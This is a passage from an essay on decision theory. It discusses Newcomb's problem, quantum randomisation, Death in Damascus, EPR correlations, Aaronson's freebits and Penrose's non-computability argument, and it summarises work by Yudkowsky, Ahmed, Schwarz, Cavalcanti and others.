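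Noise after the driver's judgement matters as little as it did with Victor. If the man sincerely means to pay but the cash machine is broken one time in ten, he still gets his ride. However, he may not be able to become willing to pay just by deciding to. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests that a human hitchhiker might have to concentrate on his gratitude to the driver.

### Is an infallible predictor different in kind?

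As p approaches 1, the expected value of one-boxing rises smoothly to $1,000,000 and that of two-boxing falls to $1,000. The advice of EDT, TDT and FDT does not change when p reaches 1. Yudkowsky considers this a virtue in a decision theory, because the difference between a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and zero should rarely change what someone prefers to do.

Some of the arguments change if the predictor cannot err. The case for two-boxing compares the two acts while holding the contents of box B fixed. With such a predictor, nobody can take both boxes and find a million dollars in box B, or take only box B and find it empty, so each comparison includes an outcome that cannot happen.

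A causal theorist can ask what "infallible" means. If it means only that the predictor never in fact makes a mistake, a player facing a full box can still take both boxes, which would be the predictor's first mistake. If it means that she cannot take both, she no longer has two options to compare.

Yudkowsky's case against CDT also weakens slightly when the predictor is fallible. If the predictor runs an exact simulation, imagining that the forecast and the choice differ means imagining that one computation gives two outputs, which is a contradiction. With a fallible predictor, a mismatch is only improbable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model or a nondeterministic player leaves the dependence between forecast and choice "weakened, but not eliminated".

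If a collapse theory is true and quantum noise can affect people's acts, no forecast of those acts can be infallible. A predictor might still know a person's dispositions perfectly, as Victor does, and in Newcomb's problem that knowledge would matter almost as much as an infallible forecast.

A tiny chance of error matters more when the player learns what the forecast was. In MacAskill's example, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her choice and put a bomb in the left-hand box if the simulation chose the right-hand one. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. A note says the predictor forecast that she would take the right-hand box, so there is a bomb in the left-hand one. MacAskill argues that FDT would have her take the left-hand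 box and burn to death. He considers this absurd, given that she knows what each box holds.

If the predictor were infallible, someone who would take the left-hand box even after reading the note could never find a bomb there. Demski therefore judges the choice by the probabilities that held before she read the note. Someone disposed to take the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time and dies once in 10²⁴ cases, so she comes out ahead on average unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. He compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who has just lost a bet at enormously favourable odds.

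One reader objected that a person who found such a note would more likely have been misinformed about the predictor. This objection matters even at ordinary levels of doubt. If she values her life at $10 million, the right-hand box is the better choice, even by Demski's standard, once there is more than a one in 100,000 chance that the bomb is there whatever she is disposed to do.

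## What happens if someone decides by a quantum coin?

Noise can make a person's choice unpredictable without her wanting it, but she can also make it unpredictable on purpose by letting a quantum event choose for her. *Newcomb's Problem dissolved?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes a perfect predictor impossible. In its example, a player called Joe waits until the predictor has filled box B or left it empty, and has gone. He then sends a single photon at a half-silvered mirror. He takes only box B if the mirror reflects the photon, and both boxes if the photon goes through. Nobody can know in advance which way the photon will go, so a prediction of Joe's choice will be right half the time, however closely the predictor has scanned his brain.

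The writer would still one-box if he had seen the predictor succeed 50 or 100 times, but he doesn't believe he would ever see that. If 100 players all used fair quantum coins, the chance of predicting all their choices correctly would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Several readers replied that Newcomb's problem requires only that some people, not everybody, be predictable when they face the boxes, and that the predictor could offer the game to players who have no mirror with them. One reader noted that volunteers in game theory experiments don't usually carry quantum devices. Another asked whether the writer would one-box against a predictor who was right 99% of the time. The writer said he would, but that his question was whether a player can take both boxes and still find the million.

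Readers also wondered why Joe would bother, since he presumably wants a million dollars more than he wants to prove the predictor wrong. Some people have the opposite preference. Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), in which Nozick comments on letters about the puzzle, includes one from Isaac Asimov. Asimov would take both boxes as a vote for free will, although he expected box B to be empty.

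A predictor can detect a player's wish to be unpredictable. A reader suggested that the predictor could leave box B empty for anyone who tried to make the forecast difficult, and the writer agreed. He had already conceded that Joe could not hide his intention from someone who had scanned every atom of his brain. Nozick's statement of the puzzle in Gardner's column includes the condition that the predictor leaves box B empty if he expects the player to base the choice on a random event. A plan to take both boxes if the next object the player sees is blue would also count.

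Nozick's condition doesn't answer every physical objection. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, wrote to the magazine that the predictor would have to collect information faster than light to know about every light signal that would reach the player's eyes. The condition covers a player who plans to let such a signal decide, but not one who happens to see something that changes her mind. This would matter to the predictor only if her choice were easy to change.

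The writer of the post suspected that Joe might not even need the mirror. He could stay undecided until the predictor left and then do whatever felt random, because a thought may depend on a single nerve signal, and that signal on a single sodium ion. A reader doubted that this would draw on quantum randomness. The doubt is reasonable, since a simple program could predict 64% of people's supposedly spontaneous button presses from the previous press. Leslie (1991) imagines a player who has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing at the last moment and as randomly as he could, and whom the predictor has forecast correctly every time. The predictor could conceivably do this if the player's "random" choices followed some pattern in his head. But if the player had used a quantum coin for even a hundred of them, the predictor could not plausibly have guessed them all by luck.

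### What the coin earns

How much a coin is worth depends on how the predictor treats people who use one. Suppose the player's coin makes her take only box B with probability p, and both boxes otherwise. The predictor knows p exactly but cannot foresee the toss. She gets the contents of box B in either case and the other $1,000 with probability 1 − p. If q is the chance that box B is full, she can therefore expect:

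q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

A predictor might fill box B whenever one-boxing is more likely than not. If a player's quantum coin gives her a 51% chance of one-boxing, she always gets the $1,000,000 and also takes the $1,000 49% of the time, so she averages $1,000,490. This is $490 more than she would get by one-boxing for certain, though the predictor is right about her only 51% of the time. A coin closer to fair that still favored one-boxing would earn her more, but always less than $1,000,500. If the coin is exactly fair, the predictor leaves box B empty and she averages $500.

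The extra $490 is a poor reward for the risk. She would do better to one-box for certain if there were more than a 0.049% chance that the predictor would misjudge the coin and leave box B empty.

Another predictor might simulate the player and give the simulation a quantum coin of its own. He would then fill box B with probability p, independently of the player's toss. With a fair coin, the player would average $500,500. Each percentage point she added to p would bring her another $9,990, so she would do best by setting p to 1 and always one-boxing.

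Under Nozick's condition, anyone who randomises finds box B empty. Someone who flips a fair coin therefore earns $500 on average, less than they would by taking both boxes.

| Predictor's rule | Certain one-boxing | p = 0.51 | Fair coin | Certain two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill box B if one-boxing is likelier than not | $1,000,000 | $1,000,490 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Fill box B with probability p | $1,000,000 | $510,490 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
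| Leave box B empty for anyone who randomises | $1,000,000 | $490 | $500 | $1,000 |

A causal theorist sees no reason to use the coin under any of these rules. She regards q as settled, so a fair coin would only make her leave $1,000 behind half the time.

The coin makes so little difference because unpredictability has no value of its own in Newcomb's problem. A player who surprises the predictor gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes when the predictor expected one, or nothing by taking one when the predictor expected both, for an average of $500,500. The two outcomes in which the predictor is right pay $1,000,000 and $1,000, which have the same average.

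The coin can be very valuable with other prizes. In a version suggested in the forum post, the prize in each box is a device worth $1,000 alone, and the two devices are worth $100,000 together. A player whose choice is predictable gets one device either way. If she tosses a fair coin and the predictor fills box B half the time, the four possible results are equally likely and worth $100,000, $1,000, $1,000 and nothing, so she averages $25,500. But if the predictor applied Nozick's condition, she would again average only $500.

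### Death in Damascus

Unpredictability matters most to someone the predictor is trying to catch. In a puzzle that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death chose yesterday where to wait, using a forecast of where she will be that is always right, and she will die if they are in the same city. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, she values her life at $1,000 and the journey costs $1.

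Under CDT, the option she should choose changes as she deliberates. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay. She then thinks there is a 90% chance that Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 to her and fleeing is worth $899. But if this inclines her to flee, Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, and staying begins to look better. The two options are equally good only when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay.

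Soares and Levinstein assume that a causal theorist at this point will choose by a sort of mental coin toss. Death has foreseen the result, so she dies whichever city she picks, and just under half the time she has also paid for the journey. An agent who follows FDT stays and keeps her dollar, because Death will be in whichever city she chooses.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed added a real coin in his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death". In Soares and Levinstein's version, travel is free, and a man offers to sell the woman, for $1, a truly indeterministic coin she can toss to decide where to go. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. Buying it raises her chance of surviving from zero to 50%.

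CDT nevertheless seems to advise against buying the coin. Death is already in one of the two cities, and the coin cannot change which. If she thinks the cities are equally likely, going to either is worth $500 to her, while following the coin is worth $499 after its $1 price. If she thinks Death is more likely to be in one city, going to the other is worth more than $500. CDT therefore never ranks the coin as the best option, so she declines to spend the dollar and dies.

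Under EDT and FDT, choosing a city herself is worth nothing, because Death will be there. Buying the coin is worth $499, and she should be willing to pay up to $500 for it. Soares and Levinstein explain that Death's location depends on what her decision function outputs. If it outputs "Aleppo", he waits in Aleppo. If it outputs "buy the coin", he knows she will buy it but still doesn't know where to wait.

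Schwarz defends CDT in *Dicing with death*, a response with the same title as Ahmed's paper. He points out that a causal theorist who cannot decide between the cities still ends up in one of them, so something in her must break the tie. Whether Death can foresee that matters as much as whether he can foresee the coin. Suppose that surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and the coin costs a small fee d. The average results are then:

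| What Death can foresee | Following CDT | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case is the third row. In the first two, the follower of CDT does better because her indecision serves as a free coin. Which row fits a real person would depend on her brain. If quantum noise can decide a choice between nearly equal options, a woman truly undecided between Aleppo and Damascus might be unpredictable even to Death, and would then have no reason to pay for a coin.

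Schwarz also doubts that CDT tells her to remain undecided in the third row. If she is undecided, she knows that Death has foreseen where she will go, and any other option looks better. But if she is certain that she will use the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better, because it seems to give her the same chance of survival without the fee. No option stays attractive once she expects to take it. He admits that this is awkward for CDT, but makes the reasoning more appealing by supposing that she would lose both arms by using the coin. Someone about to toss it could reason that Death doesn't know where she will be, so she might as well walk to Aleppo and keep her arms.

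That reasoning works only if Death did not foresee it. A woman who would abandon the coin for this reason would go to Aleppo, and in the case described in the third row, Death would have known that and be waiting for her there. Schwarz himself accepts that using the coin is the best of the unstable options.

Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they also describe a case without one. The woman can go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on the mountain, she will get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, for a net gain of $500. If Death is elsewhere, she will survive, but the climb will leave her $1 worse off. On the causal calculation, either city is better than the mountain wherever Death is. If he is waiting in a city, going there is worth $0, which is still better than losing $1 on the mountain.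 If he is on the mountain, either city is worth $1,000 and the climb only $500. Soares and Levinstein argue that every standard version of CDT therefore rules out the climb, while FDT recommends it because Death will be waiting wherever she goes, so she will get $500 on the mountain and nothing in either city.

### What the predictor can still foresee

The model of decisions as computations still applies to the woman who buys the coin. Her decision function has three possible outputs, "stay", "flee" and "buy the coin", and Death knows which one it gives. If he found this out by running a copy of her, the copy always buys a coin too. But their tosses are independent, so she and the copy go to the same city only half the time. She survives when her toss differs from the one Death relied on.

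In Newcomb's problem, the output can likewise be a plan to toss a coin with a particular value of p. All three of the predictor's rules depend on that plan, and none requires him to predict the toss. As the forum post says, nobody can reliably predict what a player who uses a quantum coin will do, but FDT compares the possible outputs of her decision function, which can still be predicted.

A deliberate toss also differs from a misfiring synapse. A woman who tosses a coin has accepted both possible acts in advance, but if involuntary noise makes her do the opposite of what she concluded, she acts against her reasons. Choosing to toss the coin also means choosing a probability, whereas an ordinary decision outputs one only in an artificial sense.

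She must also be willing to follow the coin's result. If the result is to take only box B, the usual argument for taking both boxes still applies. A player who would then ignore the coin is a two-boxer, and a predictor who understands her will treat her as one. So p is her chance of one-boxing only if she has the kind of disposition that Newcomb's problem tests.

The many-worlds interpretation describes the choice differently but leaves the payoffs unchanged. Joe one-boxes in some branches and two-boxes in others, and a predictor could know this with certainty. The predictor still could not match Joe's choice in every branch, because he filled box B or left it empty before the branches separated.

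### Correlations without ordinary causes

One reader of the forum post wondered whether box B could be entangled with Joe, so that it held the million in exactly the branches where he one-boxed. The writer could not see how the box could be entangled with a photon that Joe would send at a mirror five minutes later. That objection is fair if Joe chooses the photon himself. But a predictor who supplied the photon could have kept an entangled partner, prepared so that the two always give matching results. The predictor could measure his own photon, fill box B if the result meant "one box", and then let Joe measure the other. Joe's coin would look perfectly random, but the box would match his choice every time. Joe would average $500,500, because he would win $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half.

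Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell’s theorem*, uses entanglement to construct a game that resembles Newcomb's problem and that a laboratory could actually run. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red and a green button. Pressing one releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and the box then stops working. Her friend Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane and presses buttons at random. For each pair of boxes, the host, Bob, multiplies the two numbers. He then averages the products for each combination of colours and calculates a score, with Alice's colour first:

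F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8. If she would rather not play, she can take $1,000 and go home.

Suppose each box already contains a red and a green marble with fixed numbers. If Charlie's two marbles have the same number, the terms with Alice's green marble cancel. If they have opposite numbers, the terms with her red marble cancel. In both cases, the remaining terms add up to +2 or −2, so the average should not exceed 2. Yet Alice has seen the show many times, and almost everyone who plays wins, with a score close to 2.83. Bob explains that the boxes somehow anticipated which buttons people would press. Nobody can check, because opening a box destroys the marbles.

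In Cavalcanti's analysis, a causal theorist reasons about the marbles as she does about box B. Their numbers don't depend on what she does now, so she must not treat her choice as evidence about them. She calculates that F will be at most 2 and takes the $1,000. An evidential theorist expects to do as well as everybody else, so she plays.

Entangled particles can replace the marbles, and two measurements can replace the two buttons. The limit of 2 is then the one that experiments on Bell's theorem have exceeded, and CDT's recommendation depends on why they exceeded it. A causal theorist can accept the quantum forecast of 2.828 if distant measurements really influence each other, as in Bohmian mechanics, or if causes can act backwards in time. But Cavalcanti argues that she must keep to the limit of 2 if the world is superdeterministic, and probably also if the correlations have no cause.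 He adds that even a slight belief in either of these last two possibilities can cause trouble. If she gives them a combined probability of 1%, her average forecast of F is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 2.828, or about 2.820, and Bob need only move the winning score to 2.825, which is between her forecast and the quantum one.

This last step doesn't follow with the prizes as stated. Whichever explanation is right applies to all the boxes, so a causal theorist who gives the troublesome explanations a probability of 1% should think she is 99% likely to win. A 99% chance of a million dollars is worth far more than $1,000. She would refuse only if Bob offered her more than $990,000 not to play. Bob can exploit her slight doubt, but he has to change the prizes, not just the winning score.

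Ahmed and Caulton, in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, find a different fault. Charlie's choice is not up to Alice, so she should treat it as part of the state of the world and allow for what it tells her. They say that Cavalcanti treats both choices as actions, which makes his argument invalid. But they reach a similar conclusion with bets of their own. (EPR stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who drew attention to such correlations in 1935.)

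Their bets use two devices, each with three settings and a display that reads "yes" or "no". The displays always agree when the devices are on the same setting, and agree 25% of the time when they are on different settings. Suppose a bettor puts both devices on setting 1 and can bet that the displays will agree, winning 5 cents if they do and losing 95 cents if they don't. If she follows EDT, she accepts, because the displays always agree on the same setting. Ahmed and Caulton argue that a causal theorist who believes the displays are not causally connected may not be certain that they will agree. If the causal theorist thinks agreement is only 90% likely, she expects to lose 5 cents and refuses.

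If she is certain of it, they offer her another kind of bet. Two independent displays can be sure to agree only if each reading is certain, just as two separate coins can be sure to match only if each is sure to land a particular way. So each of the three settings must have a definite answer. There are only two possible answers, so at least two of the settings share one, and the displays should agree at least a third of the time on average across the pairs of different settings. For at least one pair, she would therefore pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the displays agree. They actually agree a quarter of the time, so she would lose 5 cents a ticket on average.

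Ahmed and Caulton consider eight explanations of the correlations, and this conflict arises under three of them. They conclude that anyone who gives some probability to any of the three has a strong reason to reject CDT. They concede that many-worlds does not produce the conflict.

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that the argument relies on a caricature of CDT. Harper helped develop the theory and wrote about Death in Damascus. They say that CDT requires people to base their expectations on the objective chances, and that experiments have shown what those chances are. Someone who thinks the correlations have no cause still thinks they are real, so she would contradict herself by treating the displays as independent. Schwarz similarly objects that Ahmed's assumptions about the chances are the ones Bell refuted in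 1964.

Ahmed and Caulton answer that the chances relevant to causal decision theory (CDT) are those on a single occasion, which can differ from long-run frequencies. In Newcomb's problem, choices and forecasts match in the long run, but the causal theorist treats the contents of box B as independent of her choice each time.

The comparison is a fair challenge, but a causal theorist can explain why she treats the two cases differently. The player's earlier state of mind causes both her choice and the forecast, so the theorist can hold that the match between them doesn't show what the choice will achieve. Entangled particles have no ordinary common cause, so she can't dismiss their correlations on the same grounds. She can therefore bet in line with quantum mechanics and still take both boxes, as long as she accepts that some non-causal connections matter to a decision. Someone who follows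 FDT already accepts this, and counts the connection between a player's reasoning and a good forecast of it as one of them.

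## Could choices be unpredictable even in probability?

Death cannot foresee how a quantum coin will land, but he knows that each side has a probability of 50%. With ordinary quantum randomness, a well-informed predictor can always know the probability of each result, because the quantum state determines it. A decision function that outputs probabilities can therefore describe a brain full of quantum noise, and the brain's copies share that function.

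The model would be harder to defend if a person had no definite probability of one-boxing, because the function would then have nothing to output. It would also be harder to defend if her choices followed from her situation in a way that no computation could reproduce, because nobody could then run her reasoning on a computer the way the experimenters ran Andy's.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

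Economists call uncertainty "Knightian" when nobody has a reliable way to express it as a probability. The term is named after Frank Knight, who wrote about such uncertainty in the 1920s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares two examples in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Almost everyone will give a 50% probability that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now. But reasonable people will give very different probabilities that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years, and there is no agreed method for deciding who is right.

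Someone who is uncertain in this way might say that the chance of a homeowner defaulting on a mortgage is between 10% and 30%, and refuse to be more exact. Mathematically, she uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, as Kosoy and Appel did to represent uncertainty about mathematics.

Programmers have to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. A program that fails only when its random number generator produces 3456 will rarely fail. But programmers don't know how often users will need to type that number, so a program that fails only when a user types it could fail every day.

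Aaronson thinks a choice can be free only if it is subject to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be expressed in probabilities. He imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms. If an engineer replaced the atoms with a pseudo-random program, it would be odd to say that the robot had lost its free will, so chance alone cannot have provided it. He considers much of free will outside science and does not claim that Knightian uncertainty is enough for it. He asks whether any physically possible machine could scan a person without harming her and then give accurate probabilities for what she will do, given what she later sees and hears. If no machine could, she has what he calls Knightian freedom.

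### Freebits

Aaronson's proposal starts from the fact that the accepted laws of physics describe how the state of the universe changes, but not what state it began in or how probable each possible initial state was. In a classical world, a predictor could get around this by measuring the part of the world that interested her. But nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or learn it fully by measuring it. If some of the universe's original quantum states have survived undisturbed, a predictor might have no way to discover them and no basis for assigning them probabilities.

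He calls these hypothetical leftovers "freebits". To count as a freebit, a qubit (a two-state quantum system, such as the polarisation of a photon) must have probabilities that no one could correctly work out, even if they could measure anything in the universe, including the qubit itself. An ordinary bit could not qualify, because a predictor could read it without disturbing it.

Most puzzling quantum states would fail this test. Suppose physicists detect photons whose polarisations have a slight, slowly drifting bias. If the photons come from a laser in the next room, a predictor could have examined the laser and calculated the drift. Aaronson calls the facts about the laser a "past macroscopic determinant". Even if freebits once influenced how someone set up the laser, the predictor can measure the laser and ignore everything before it. A freebit's history must run back to the early universe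 without passing through such a determinant.

One candidate is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. Many of its photons have travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Aaronson points out that the hot matter that emitted the photons might count as a macroscopic determinant, and that someone deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would presumably lack freedom until she came out. He concludes that this radiation could be at most part of the explanation.

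The freebit must then affect a choice. In Aaronson's example, an electron in the brain absorbs a photon, which slightly shifts a few molecules near an ion channel. The channel opens and its neuron fires, causing other neurons to fire. This is the usual chain of amplification, except that nobody can give probabilities for the event that starts it.

Aaronson also offers an unusual account of cause and effect, similar to Stoica's. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so he suggests that we could regard a choice today as fixing the freebit's earlier state, rather than the reverse. The choice is equally hard to predict on either view. To prevent paradoxes, he allows choices to fix only microscopic facts that nobody could have recorded without risk of disturbing them, and he doesn't allow those facts to cause anything else.

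### What would refute the proposal

Aaronson describes himself as sceptical of the freebit picture. He claims only that it is consistent with known physics and that evidence could refute it. Any of these discoveries would do so:

- Scientists learn to predict people as accurately as comets.
- Physicists find a simple description of the universe's initial quantum state.
- Every quantum state that could tip a decision turns out to have a past macroscopic determinant.
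- The brain takes too long to amplify quantum events. Ten seconds would be acceptable, but a year would not.
- The events that tip decisions also leave traces elsewhere, which a predictor could measure without touching the brain.

The proposal's strongest point is speed, since small disturbances spread through networks of neurons in a fraction of a second. Its weakest point is the source of freebits. Andrew Foland, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that the microwave background came from a hot plasma that physicists understand well, so the plasma would hide anything older, as the laser does. Particles that could pass through the plasma would hardly interact with a brain. Aaronson replied that physicists once thought the radiation from black holes carried no information about what had fallen in, and now have evidence that it does. He admitted that a detailed study of the plasma might rule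 out the microwave background as a source, and he was reluctant to rely on undiscovered particles. The objection isn't conclusive, but the theory still has no known carrier for freebits.

### Newcomb's predictor and the need for a copy

Aaronson would take one box, for a reason that does not depend on FDT. A player could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so he infers that a reliable predictor would have to simulate her in enough detail to create a second copy of her. While she is deciding, she can't tell whether she is the player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty.

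Suppose she assigns probability s to being the simulation and cares about what the real player wins. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 with probability s, and two-boxing gains $1,000 with probability 1 − s. If s is above 1 in 1,001, even a causal theorist who accepts this reasoning should take one box.

If freebits make brains impossible to copy, this type of predictor cannot exist. But Aaronson goes too far in inferring that reliable prediction requires a copy. Few players will base their choice on the spelling of a friend's name, and a predictor who fails with those few can still be right about most people. Aaronson wrote a simple program that predicted which of two keys people would press about 70% of the time. He also accepts that a digital imitation of someone, built from harmless measurements, might fool her closest friends for decades. Such an imitation could probably predict whether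 she would take one box or two.

### The weather and the gerbil

Aaronson argues that even if tiny unknown events make brains free, the weather isn't free, because it is unpredictable only in the ordinary, probabilistic way. A supercomputer using the best measurements quantum mechanics allows might give a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but would hardly change the 23%, because the forecast already averages over countless small disturbances.

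He thinks brains may differ from the weather because a neuron fires only when its input crosses a threshold. A change that pushes one critical neuron over its threshold might alter the probability of a decision, and the decision might alter the rest of the person's life. The long-lasting consequences are real, but the threshold does not separate brains from the weather as clearly as he suggests. Synapses constantly fail at random, so a forecast for a brain, like one for the weather, averages over many small disturbances.

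In the second objection, which Aaronson considers the most serious, a computer runs a deterministic program that converses as well as a person. Sensors track a gerbil running about in a box across the room and send its movements to the computer, which uses them to choose between options that seem about equally good. If the gerbil's movements are subject to Knightian uncertainty, the combined system has both intelligence and Knightian freedom. Disconnecting the gerbil would remove the freedom but leave the computer just as intelligent. The source of the uncertainty doesn't seem any more important if it is in the brain's neurons and synapses instead.

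Aaronson answers that an engineer can replace the gerbil without changing the program, but it may be impossible to separate a brain's thinking from its microscopic noise in the same way. To copy the thinking, tiny robots might have to measure smaller and smaller details of the brain, until they disturbed the quantum states they were trying to record. He asks whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning larger-scale features that contain everything relevant to thought, carry out an ordinary computation, and are affected by anything smaller only as random noise with known probabilities.

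This matters for the model because treating noise as an input or a malfunction assumes that we can tell the noise from the procedure. Without a clean layer, there might be no exact point where the woman's reasoning ends and the noise begins. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem does not need a complete description of her thinking. If her belief that one-boxing pays is stored in many strong connections between neurons, he might be able to read it even if he could not read finer details of her mind.

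### What the critics say

Readers of LessWrong debated the proposal under *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson*, a summary of his essay. Yudkowsky objected that a probability describes what someone knows, not the thing they are uncertain about. He gave the number 103,993 a 20% chance of being prime. The number is prime, so the 20% measured only his ignorance. He regards Knightian uncertainty as also a state of mind, which he is in when he estimates the same probability on different occasions and gets different answers. In his view, looking for something in physics that corresponds to it confuses our thoughts with the world. He added that people in this state must still turn their uncertainty into betting odds to make consistent decisions.

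Aaronson answered that the usual arguments for exact probabilities assume that a rational person will accept one side of any bet. Someone who puts the chance of a mortgage default between 10% and 30% could pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the homeowner defaults, sell one for 30 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. This is reasonable if she is free to refuse. Newcomb's predictor has to fill the box or leave it empty, so he needs some rule for acting on a range, though the rule doesn't have to reduce the range to a single probability.

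Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could give every possible state of the freebit equal weight, simulate the person for each one, and calculate the probabilities of her choices. Aaronson asked how it would know that equal weights were right. In his example, the universe contains two almost identical Earths. A woman takes a new job on one and stays where she is on the other, which suggests a 50% probability that she takes the job. If she also stays on a third Earth that is not quite so similar, the probability might be one in three, and physics provides no rule for whether to count that Earth. The reader replied that the superintelligence could use the symmetry of the qubit's possible states instead of counting Earths.

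Aaronson warned that small errors in the weights would add up over thousands of freebits. If a forecaster gave each of 1,000 freebits a 50% chance of a certain result, and the result occurred 60% of the time, she would expect about 500 occurrences and find about 600. Her forecast for the whole series would be badly wrong, but her probability for any single freebit would be off by only ten percentage points. A predictor could make a much larger error than that and still be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem.

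Another criticism is that thermal noise would overwhelm any effect of the freebits. A reader argued that such noise is abundant in cells and already makes an animal hard for predators to predict, so evolution had no reason to give freebits a special role. Aaronson had told another reader that random molecular motion does not prevent someone from assigning accurate probabilities to choices if the brain uses it only as a source of random numbers, and that nobody yet knows whether it does.

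In the simple model of noisy choice, a freebit's effect on the probability depends on the size of its push relative to the noise. If a woman's reasons are exactly balanced, ordinary noise gives her a 50% chance of one-boxing. A freebit that adds a push one-thousandth as large as the noise's standard deviation raises that chance to 50.04%, and a push one-tenth as large raises it to about 54%. So even when the choice is close, a freebit's push would have to be comparable to the combined effect of billions of molecules to make the probability seriously uncertain, and for a settled choice it would have to be much larger.

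Aaronson knows of no way to prove that uncertainty is Knightian, because someone could always find a better theory that supplied the probabilities. Ruling out Knightian uncertainty would be easier, but scientists would need a model that gives accurate probabilities for what people do, passes repeated tests, and traces the remaining randomness to known quantum events. Physicists have such models for many complicated systems of particles, but nobody has one for a human brain.

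### A decision function without exact probabilities

Even if freebits exist, the model can still work if its function outputs ranges of probabilities. Suppose we know only that a predictor is right between 80% and 95% of the time. One-boxing is then worth between $800,000 and $950,000, and two-boxing between $51,000 and $201,000. A follower of FDT should one-box if the predictor's accuracy depends on her reasoning, because one-boxing is better at every point in the range.

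The advice becomes unclear only if the range includes the break-even accuracy of 50.05%. If the predictor might be right from 40% to 95% of the time, one-boxing is worse at the bottom of the range and better at the top. The player then needs an extra rule, such as comparing the lowest expected payoffs, which are $400,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, she could infer nothing about the prediction from her own reasoning, and the argument for one-boxing would fail. Nothing in Aaronson's proposal implies a range that wide for people with firm views.

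### Penrose and choices that no computer can reproduce

Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding is not computable. He developed a 1961 argument by the philosopher John Lucas, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument concerns a program M that evaluates mathematical statements and never makes a mistake, though it sometimes answers "I don't know". Gödel's methods let us write a mathematical statement equivalent to "M will never affirm this statement". If M affirmed it, the statement would be false and M would have made a mistake. So M never affirms it, and the statement is therefore true. Since we can recognize the truth of a statement that M never affirms, Penrose concluded that no program can capture what mathematicians understand.

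The main logical objection is that we know the statement is true only if we know that M never makes a mistake. The argument proves that the statement is true if M never errs, and a program that reasons about arithmetic can prove that too. If M completely described a mathematician's mind, it would be too complicated for anyone to tell by inspection that it was free of error. Real mathematicians do make mistakes. A person could therefore be running a program without knowing which one, or whether it was reliable. Aaronson adds that we could equally write "Penrose will never affirm this statement", which Penrose could not affirm without contradicting himself, although a computer could.

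This objection defeats the argument as a proof, but does not show that minds are computable. Penrose would also need physical laws that no computer can simulate, and a way for neurons to use them. According to Aaronson, Penrose's best evidence for such laws is a theorem that no algorithm can always determine whether two four-dimensional spaces have the same basic shape, and a speculation that quantum gravity involves sums over such spaces. Penrose's idea that microtubules give the brain access to these laws has no clear experimental support either.

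If Penrose were right, "computation" would be the wrong word, but a person could still have a fixed decision function, since a function can be definite without being computable. For example, every program either eventually stops or doesn't, but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine which for all programs. Two people whose brains followed the same non-computable process would give the same answers, so their choices could depend on a common function, as FDT requires. But a computer simulation like Andy's could not fully reproduce that function.

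The predictor might still correctly predict which boxes a player takes. Non-computability applies only to an unlimited range of questions, since for any finite list some program stores the answers. The predictor would have difficulty with a player who resolved to one-box only if a certain program eventually stops, and who could tell whether it does when no computer could. Penrose's argument gives no reason to think people choose boxes this way.

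### Torn decisions

The philosophers Robert Kane and Mark Balaguer both defend versions of libertarianism, which here means the view that people have free will and that it requires some of their choices to be undetermined. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Kane describes a businesswoman who sees someone being attacked in an alley while she is on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to protect her career. Kane suggests that a conflict like this makes her brain sensitive to quantum events, so nothing settles in advance whether she will stop or go on to the meeting. Either way, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. He calls such choices "self-forming actions" because they shape the person's character and later decisions.

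Balaguer's *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010) concerns "torn decisions", in which a person thinks two or more options are tied for best and chooses without breaking the tie. He argues that if nothing outside her conscious reasoning settles such a choice, she settles it herself. Whether these choices are undetermined is a question for science. Aaronson reports that Balaguer asked neuroscientists about it. Sebastian Seung told him it was more a question for physics, and Christof Koch told him nobody knew how much of the noise in neurons comes from quantum events.

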